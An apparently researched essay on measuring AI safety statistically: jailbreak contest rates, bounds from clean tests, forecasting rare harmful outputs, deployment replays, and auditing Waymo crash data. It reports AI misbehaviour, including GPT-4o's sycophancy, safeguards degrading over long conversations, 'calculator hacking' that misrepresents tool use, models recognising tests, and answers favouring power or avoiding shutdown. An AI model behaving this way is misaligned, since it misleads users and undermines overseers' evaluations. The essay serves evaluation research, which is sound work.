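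The success rate per chat depends on when people stop. Someone who first succeeds on the fiftieth chat and then moves on has a rate of 2%. If they repeated the successful attack 50 more times, their rate would rise to about 50%, even though the model was no weaker. A contest that rewards unique breaks gives people little reason to repeat an attack, but other campaigns may give them more.

OpenAI's o3 was one of two models that joined near the end. It had 13,958 chats, while most of the others had between 60,000 and 120,000. Its rate of 2.50% is based on enough successful attacks that chance is a minor concern, but the attackers who faced it had weeks of practice on other models and little time to learn its weaknesses. Its sixth place, between models at 2.44% and 2.56%, therefore means very little.

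The contest later supplied attacks for the benchmark in the Opus 4.5 system card. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked against several models and left out the many failures. So Opus 4.5's 4.7% attack success rate on the benchmark doesn't show that it is weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 1.47% rate in the contest.

### What repairs hide

Developers usually fix the weaknesses that a campaign finds, and may publish only the result after the fixes. VentureBeat reports that outside testers' attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first and less than 1% of the time within two weeks of patching. The second figure shows whether the patches worked, but only the first shows how the model did against attacks its developer had not yet patched, and future attackers will bring new ones.

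Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses. A campaign finds 12, the developer repairs them, and the attacks that found them now fail. The developer can truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, although eight weaknesses remain.

Results from before the repairs can help estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found. Suppose two teams work independently on the same unrepaired model. One finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses. That puts the total at

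12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different weaknesses between them, so about four remain. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The estimate is usually too low for a red-team campaign, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses. No estimate is possible if the developer fixes the weaknesses the first team found before the second team starts, because the two lists can't overlap.

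The count of testing hours also restarts after each repair. If a 3,000-hour campaign leads to a repair after 2,800 hours and finds nothing more, only 200 hours of testing apply to the final version. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one successful attack per 67 hours instead of one per 1,000. The problem is worse if the developer keeps repairing and testing until a week passes without a successful attack, because the results then determine when testing ends, which is known as optional stopping.

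Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged throughout the public challenge. It argues that this made the test harder for the classifiers than real use, where the company could watch for suspicious users and update the classifiers. That is a fair point, and a developer could publish a second result for the system with monitoring and repairs. The developer would need to report how long each repair took, since attackers can use a weakness until it is fixed.

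### What recent system cards disclose

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports the effort behind several tests, according to SC Media. A public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, but it did find two jailbreaks that worked only for specific, simpler tasks. A private programme with 2,000 submissions found none. An outside company, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

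The rule of three gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours for the public programme and one success per seven hours for the 20-hour test. The 20-hour test could therefore have missed a weakness that a skilled person would find in a day. It also used an older model, Opus 4.8, with Fable's safeguards.

Later summaries give conclusions in words. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", and it uses nearly the same words for Fable 5.1. This statement doesn't cover jailbreaks of lower severity, and a reader can't calculate any bound from it without knowing how many hours and attempts were behind it. The card for the company's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still has a section on prompt injection, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's review,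 *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI puts more emphasis on comparisons between models. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, it describes a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" and says it checks that the model withstands jailbreaks from earlier testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its in-house jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

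How much of that improvement would carry over to new attacks depends on where the tests came from. If people collected them by looking for attacks that beat the old model, even a new model that was equally weak overall would probably do better on them, because its weaknesses would lie in different places. This is regression to the mean again. A fairer comparison would have new attackers spend equal time on both models.

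In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what the leading developers publish about their red-teaming. It noted that OpenAI's system card lacked figures on how attack success rises with persistence, and cited an outside test of GPT-5.2 in which the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over longer conversations. For Google, the comparison lists outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. Naming the testers helps readers judge their skill, but not how much testing they did.

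### Why developers limit detail

Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of how they built the classifiers "to preserve system security". Security is a good reason to withhold working attacks and the exact design of the defences. They also chose questions for the bounty programme whose answers would not be dangerous to spread, and blacked out parts of the sample answers in the paper.

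Details of the grading can also be sensitive. Sharma and colleagues found that participants in the bounty programme mostly succeeded by exploiting how the researchers scored answers, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested. Publishing the full scoring guide would make the grading easier to exploit. But in later campaigns, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with scoring guides and found that this improved submissions. A developer can do the same while keeping the guides for the actual questions private.

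Commercial interests also affect what gets reported. The published results of the Gray Swan challenge left seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request. Attacks on these models succeeded between 2.99% and 4.64% of the time, so none was among the most or least robust. The laboratories that sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks, but the public couldn't tell which products those seven results were for.

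A developer's reasons for secrecy don't justify leaving out the basic facts about a red-team campaign. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that it ran from March to May, that 40 experts worked 2,000 hours, or that the developer fixed a flaw in the sixth week. If a developer has good reason to keep some details secret, it could show the full record to an outside evaluator, who could confirm the published dates and counts without revealing the attacks.

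## Applying a short test to a long deployment

A developer might test a chatbot on 10,000 conversations and then release it for a billion. If a harmful behaviour never appears in the test, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would occur 300,000 times in a billion conversations. In general, if a behaviour never appears in m test conversations, the upper bound for a deployment of n conversations is about 3n/m cases.

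| Test conversations, none harmful | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases in a billion conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The test would have to be three times as large as the deployment to bring the bound down to a single case. The true rate may be far lower than the bound implies.

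Models that look equally good in a small test can also differ a lot at this scale. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates how often language models fail on variations of a single school maths problem. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time. In a test of 1,000 variations, gpt-oss-20b would have a 78% chance of a perfect score and Qwen2.5-Math-7B a 54% chance. Over a billion variations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would make 360,000 more mistakes than gpt-oss-20b.

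### The precedent from driving

Carmakers faced this problem first. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the human death rate. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety, so developers could not do so before release.

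Waymo's driverless cars have almost certainly driven that distance by now, but they did so while carrying passengers, so the evidence that was supposed to come before deployment was collected during it.

The 275 million miles are also enough only if nobody dies. After one death the fleet would need 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two, 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

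### Forecasting from near misses

The RAND researchers urged the industry to find other ways of judging safety. For language models, one possibility is to use near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 tries, and a test that records only the refusal loses this information.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast the worst query in a deployment much larger than the test:

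1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. The direct way is to sample many answers to the same query and count.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the queries by score. In a test of m queries, about i in every m + 1 queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
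4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, so that ln(share) = a × score + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment. The forecast score is −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line becomes nearly straight far enough into the tail. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor.

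Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in a hundred has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in a thousand has a 0.1% chance. If p is this chance, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. The forecast multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
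| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, the test would almost certainly have found no failures. The forecast shows that at least one of a million users will probably send a query that causes a failure about one time in eighteen.

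If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and forecast it from the same line as the risk from the worst query. They found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, which they compared with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model's output probabilities.

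Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors averaged less than two percentage points.

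For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. When no test query produced that information more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast gave warning in 75% of cases.

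They also tested ordinary use, with no attacker. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the worst prompt's probability of producing a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer would most want a forecast for questions where no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, but on those questions the error was 14 points, only slightly better than the bell curve's error of 18.

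The longest extrapolation in these experiments covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend that far, but generating enough queries to check would have been too expensive. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

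### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Jones and colleagues trace the errors in their forecasts to several causes. Chance variation among the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why they overestimated more often than they underestimated. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying cause is a rare kind of query that the test doesn't contain. If one query in 100,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including none, while a deployment of ten million will include about 100. A line fitted to the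 other queries' scores can't predict how the model will respond to those.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The danger is that a model can also become predictable by failing more often. When they trained without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks the parts of the training signal that would raise a query's risk.

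Checking whether a tail has the right shape requires much more data than fitting a line to it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the shape of the worst 5% of toxicity scores with 2,000 prompts and found an apparently large difference between two versions of a model. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank thirtyfold and was negligible. The smaller sample had passed a standard test of whether the curve fitted the data. Zhou calculates that detecting a modest difference in shape takes at least 1,570 scores from the tail. Jones and colleagues' method uses ten, so it has to assume the shape.

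### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

The first step of the forecast is expensive if a query works only once in 10,000 tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and give each answer a weight:

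weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the unsafe version

The estimate of the original model's risk is the average weight across all of the unsafe version's answers, with harmless answers counted as zero. For example, if a tenth of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's estimated risk is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

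They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can alter a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. A low risk estimate for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

The study's forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the forecasting task was easy. The study used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment. The deployment was only about twice as large as the test, and nearly every request in it also appeared in the test with different wording.

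In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to the model's internals. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a behaviour that a fifth of the prompts produce after three rounds has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They can estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts are strings of tokens selected by a mathematical procedure, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

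### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the test more like deployment. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

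OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

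A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well as the replays overall. The replays gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These changes matter most, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change this much.

Choosing which past conversations to replay also means choosing an evaluation window. Williams and colleagues used traffic from a long period, partly to allow for seasonal changes, and later found signs that the most recent conversations would have worked better. When they replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

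Research has found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. Changes to the system prompt may partly explain this. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is right for the first month after release can be wrong for the third.

Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. GPT-5.2 labelled almost all traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic. Replaying real traffic therefore helps with that problem, but it does little to reveal very rare behaviours. OpenAI says its method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

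### The system changes

Even a perfect test of one version of a model provides little evidence about the next version. OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by the following spring. A safety record for "GPT-4o" over that year would have combined results from several different models.

OpenAI's April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

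Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it decided to release the update based on the evaluation and user results. It has since called this the wrong decision.

A larger test of the same kind would probably not have helped, because sycophancy was common enough for people to notice within days. The live comparison counted signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like flattery at first. The update had also added those ratings to the model's training, so the test partly rewarded the fault it should have caught. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it conceded that it had focused too much on short-term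 feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. A developer therefore can't treat clean tests of separate changes as a test of the finished model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach a very large number of people.

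### Conversations outlast the test

A model's behaviour can also change within a single conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

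Suppose the safeguards fail in 1 of 100,000 replies during the first 100 replies of a conversation, and in 1 of 1,000 after that. A developer who tests 1,000 conversations of ten replies each has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If none occur, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per 10,000 replies. The true rate after the first 100 replies is more than three times that bound. A user who receives 300 replies in one conversation has an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure.

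Extending the test to a million short conversations would make the bound much tighter and even more misleading for this person. The developer needs to test long conversations and report their failure rate separately, because an average over all replies would mostly reflect the short ones.

The formula (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance of completing n tasks without a failure, has the same weakness because it assumes the tasks are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that long conversations and AI agents' work violate this assumption, since each step depends on what came before. For example, an agent that makes a mistake early may build on it for hours.

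The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that a since-updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The remaining failure rate, below 5%, can't be multiplied by the number of ChatGPT users, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI has also introduced evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for recognising risk that emerges gradually.

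The replay method only partly covers long conversations. A replayed conversation can contain many messages, but the new model writes just one reply, so the replay can't show how the user and the new model would influence each other over the following hours. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies. This is somewhat reassuring about average rates, but less so about the rare conversations that go badly wrong over weeks.

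### Less time to test

Competition between developers can shorten testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it was confident in its methods.

The reply is partly right, because days are a poor measure of exposure. A computer can run more test conversations overnight than a team of people could in six months. But automated tests mostly look for failures that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find new ones. Suppose a skilled tester takes 100 hours on average to find a certain flaw, with the same chance of success in every hour. The tester would miss it 67% of the time in a 40-hour week, and 82% of the time in a 20-hour test like the one by 10a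 Labs. After 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, the chance of missing it is practically zero.

Twenty-five testers could put in the same 1,000 hours in one week, but many short efforts are probably a weaker test than a few long ones, as in Anthropic's bounty programme. Outside testers may also receive an early version of the model, and their hours then apply only partly to the released version.

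A developer that can't wait could release the model in stages. By the rule of three, after 10,000 clean test conversations, a first release limited to 100,000 conversations could produce up to about 30 cases of the harmful behaviour, compared with up to 300,000 in a release of a billion. If those 100,000 are also clean, the developer can allow a million, and so on, with the same limit of about 30 cases at each stage. OpenAI took a step in this direction after the sycophancy update by planning an extra trial phase for volunteers before some releases. Staging works only if the developer can detect the behaviour at each stage and keeps the same version throughout.

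## Checking a published claim against other windows

On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries over its 270 million driverless miles. The number comes from the company's Safety Impact Data Hub, the web page that holds its public safety record. Anyone can check a claim like this by recomputing it for other dates, places and definitions:

1. Write down the claimed window.
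2. Obtain the full series of results, including old releases.
3. Subtract successive cumulative totals to recover the newest period.
4. Recompute the rate over rolling windows.
5. Split the record by place and by version.
6. Check that the benchmark covers the same period and the same kind of driving.
7. Publish the range of results.

### What the claim covers

The record runs from September 2020 to June 2026. It covers driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and compares them with human driving on surface streets. It excludes newer services such as those in Houston and Dallas, which opened to passengers in February 2026.

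An injury crash counts no matter who was at fault, but only if the Waymo hit something or was hit. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the crash doesn't count. Police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles, so this rule keeps the comparison fair.

The figure of 841 counts crashes rather than people, and Waymo assumes in a footnote that each crash would have injured at least one person. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 183. The difference, 841, is the number of injury crashes avoided only if every Waymo mile replaced a mile driven by an average human driver. If half of the miles replaced no human driving, the cars avoided about 512 − 183 = 329 crashes. The comparison of rates, 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, doesn't need this assumption, so it is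 the better claim to check.

### Recovering the newest quarter

The hub's main page gives crash rates rounded to two decimals. Because crashes come in whole numbers, a reader can recover the counts from each city's rate and mileage. In Los Angeles, Waymo reports 0.86 injury crashes per million miles over 67.098 million miles, or about 57.7 crashes. The count must be 58, because 57 would give a rate of 0.85 and 59 a rate of 0.88.

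The same calculation for all five cities gives 183 crashes through June 2026. The previous release, which covers Waymo's 220.6 million miles through March, gives 156. The difference is 27 crashes in the second quarter of 2026.

| City | Crashes to March | Crashes to June | New crashes | New miles (millions) | New rate per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 47 | 58 | 11 | 15.3 | 0.72 |
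| San Francisco | 47 | 55 | 8 | 15.3 | 0.52 |
| Phoenix | 46 | 52 | 6 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| Austin | 11 | 11 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.62 |
| All | 156 | 183 | 27 | 50.7 | 0.53 |

The same subtraction works for the benchmark. March's 156 crashes were 707 fewer than expected, so the expected total was 863. By June it was 1,024, which leaves 161 expected crashes in the new miles. The 27 actual crashes in those miles were 83% fewer than that. The 95% interval for a count of 27 runs from about 18 to 39, or 76% to 89% fewer than expected. The claim therefore holds for the recent quarter as well as for the long-run average.

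The rate fell from 0.71 before April to 0.53 after it, but this is too little evidence to conclude that the cars improved. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, a fall at least this large would happen about one time in ten. Late reports may also add to the newest count.

Austin had no injury crashes that quarter, a result that would be easy to publicize, but its underlying rate could still have been as high as the rate for all five cities. By the rule of three, the upper bound for Austin is 0.57 per million miles, slightly above the five-city rate.

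Subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives an accurate rate for the months between only if both totals cover the same places. Waymo's data through December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles in four cities, with about 122 injury crashes. Subtracting those figures from the March totals gives 34 crashes in 49.9 million miles, or 0.68 per million. But the March release added Atlanta's whole history, including driving from before January. The other four cities had 29 crashes in 44.5 million miles, or 0.65 per million. The error is small because Atlanta accounts for only 5.4 million of the added miles.

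Waymo added Atlanta late because the city's results were "not yet statistically significant". If Waymo adds cities only once their results are significant, a city where its cars were no safer than humans might never be added. A mileage threshold set in advance would avoid this. There is no sign that Waymo was hiding a bad result, since Atlanta's injury crash rate was 86% below its benchmark when the city was added.

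### Rolling windows

Three releases are enough for an auditor to compare several periods. Using only the four cities that appear in all three releases makes the periods comparable.

| Window, four cities | Injury crashes | Miles (millions) | Rate per million | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start to December 2025 | 122 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| January to March 2026 | 29 | 44.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.94 |
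| April to June 2026 | 25 | 47.5 | 0.53 | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| January to June 2026 | 54 | 92.0 | 0.59 | 0.44 to 0.77 |

All the intervals overlap, and even the highest upper limit, 0.94, is far below the human benchmark of nearly 4.

Waymo's downloadable files allow a longer series. One file gives the month of every crash, but another gives only the total miles to date in each city. An auditor should take all the crashes from the newest file, which includes any corrections, and calculate the mileage for each window by subtracting the totals in one release from those in the next. That gives roughly quarterly windows back to the middle of 2024. The hub's first release (Waymo, 2024) already covered 22 million miles, so those miles have to stay in one window unless the auditor finds mileage for shorter periods elsewhere.

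#### A figure that improves by itself

The same arithmetic applies to crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo reported 92% fewer of these than expected through December 2025, 94% fewer through March and 95% fewer through June. Each percentage works out to three crashes. The figure improved because the expected number rose from about 38 to 58 as the cars drove further.

Half a year without a new serious crash, when human drivers would have had many, is a strong result if the count is complete, but it may not be. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report before publication. Recent crashes are the most likely to lack a report. An auditor should ask how many cases are still unknown, then recompute the rate with all of them counted as serious.

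### Splitting by city and by version

In the June release, Waymo had 65% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Most of the difference between the cities comes from the benchmark, which was 2.49 crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates were 0.86 and 0.67.

San Francisco also strongly affects the overall figure. It accounted for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers. Outside San Francisco, Waymo had 128 injury crashes against an expected 471, or 73% fewer. Readers in Phoenix or Los Angeles should give more weight to their own city's figure than to the overall 82%.

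The hub's data can't be split by software or hardware version, because Waymo doesn't publish miles by version. Waymo defends this by saying that smaller portions of the data have less statistical power, and that safety researchers often pool several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. It also says that more mileage will make it possible to analyse shorter periods.

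Waymo's driverless cars have now driven that many miles. They drove about as far in the second quarter of 2026 alone as they did from 2021 to 2024. Even ten million miles on one version would be enough to compare it with human drivers, who would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance. Ranking versions against each other would take far more miles, because Waymo's cars have so few crashes.

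### Does the benchmark match?

Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the post that accompanied the March data, says the company compared its cars with humans in the same areas "over the same period". The names of Waymo's downloadable files suggest otherwise, because up to the September 2025 release they include the label "2022benchmark", and most of Waymo's miles are much more recent than 2022.

Teoh and colleagues calculated that between 2022 and 2024, human drivers' injury crashes per million miles rose from 1.21 to 1.61 in Phoenix and fell from 1.39 to 1.09 in San Francisco. If Waymo's benchmarks date from 2022 and changed by the same proportions, using 2024 instead would change its result from 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 78% fewer in Phoenix, and from 90% to 87% fewer in San Francisco. Even if the human rate had halved everywhere, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

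Benchmarks also change between releases. San Francisco's benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 per million miles between March and June. The newest miles would need a benchmark of only about 4.3 for driving patterns alone to explain the drop. That is possible because Waymo had been expanding around the Bay Area, but the company may also have revised the benchmark for older miles.

One Phoenix figure is harder to explain by where the cars drove. Waymo reports exactly 89.50% fewer serious crashes in both releases. With one actual crash, that implies 9.5 expected crashes each time, even though the cars had driven another 11.6 million miles by the later release. Either Waymo revised the benchmark for miles it had already counted, or one of the pages contains an error.

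Subtracting expected crashes is therefore less reliable than subtracting actual ones. Applying June's benchmark for each city to the new miles gives about 202 expected crashes in the quarter instead of 161, and the reduction becomes 87%.

### The insurance institute's result

Teoh and colleagues' study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is the most useful outside comparison. It found a smaller reduction than Waymo's, but it measured something different over an earlier period.

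| | Insurance institute | Waymo's hub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | September 2020 to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Main outcome | Crashes a reasonable person would or might report to police | Crashes with an alleged injury |
| Waymo crashes | 64 | 183 |
| Human drivers | Whole urban area around each city | Weighted towards the places where Waymo drives |
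| Correction for unreported human crashes | None | Yes |
| Reduction | 68% | 82% |

Much of the gap comes from which crashes are counted. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. In San Francisco, it found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes but 76% fewer injury crashes.

Gaps in police records probably account for part of this. In the institute's data, 53% of human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, probably because many minor crashes in San Francisco never reach the police data. That makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo cited the same problem in June 2025, when it removed police-reported crashes from the hub's main page but kept them in the download. In the first release, these crashes had shown the smallest reduction, at 48%, compared with 73% for injuries and 84% for airbag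 deployments.

The result also depends on the institute's judgement about which crashes a person would report. It classed 39 of the 64 crashes as "maybe" reportable and counted them all, to be cautious. Counting only the 25 definite cases would raise the reduction from 68% to 88%. The choice of years made much less difference, since leaving out 2021 did not change the overall conclusions.

In Austin, the study found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%. Waymo's rate is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which includes the human rate of 3.48, so the result is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84%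 fewer injury crashes there.

David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute expects its method of reading every crash narrative to become impractical as the fleets grow.

### Three times as many crashes, half the rate

*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The figures come from a dashboard that the researcher Matthew Raifman and colleagues built from government data. The headline says Waymo tripled its crashes, but the article explains that the fleet grew and the number of crashes per mile fell.

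| Los Angeles | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 69 | 219 | 3.2 times as many |
| Driverless miles (millions) | 5.0 | 32.7 | 6.5 times as many |
| Crashes per million miles | 13.7 | 6.7 | 51% lower |

The mileage comes from the insurance institute's paper and Waymo's December release. The rates are approximate because the dashboard covers the whole county and may include crashes during testing with a safety driver. The federal reporting rule also changed in June 2025, so the later count may omit some minor crashes.

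The rise in crashes involving Waymos and the fall in their crash rate are both real. Residents saw three times as many crashes, and a city planning for blocked lanes or emergency calls needs that count rather than the rate.

Enrico also reports that the crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. If the 2023 rate is for Los Angeles, where Waymo drove only 140,000 driverless miles that year, it is based on about eight crashes, which makes it a weak starting point. Starting from 2024 shows a smaller improvement, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

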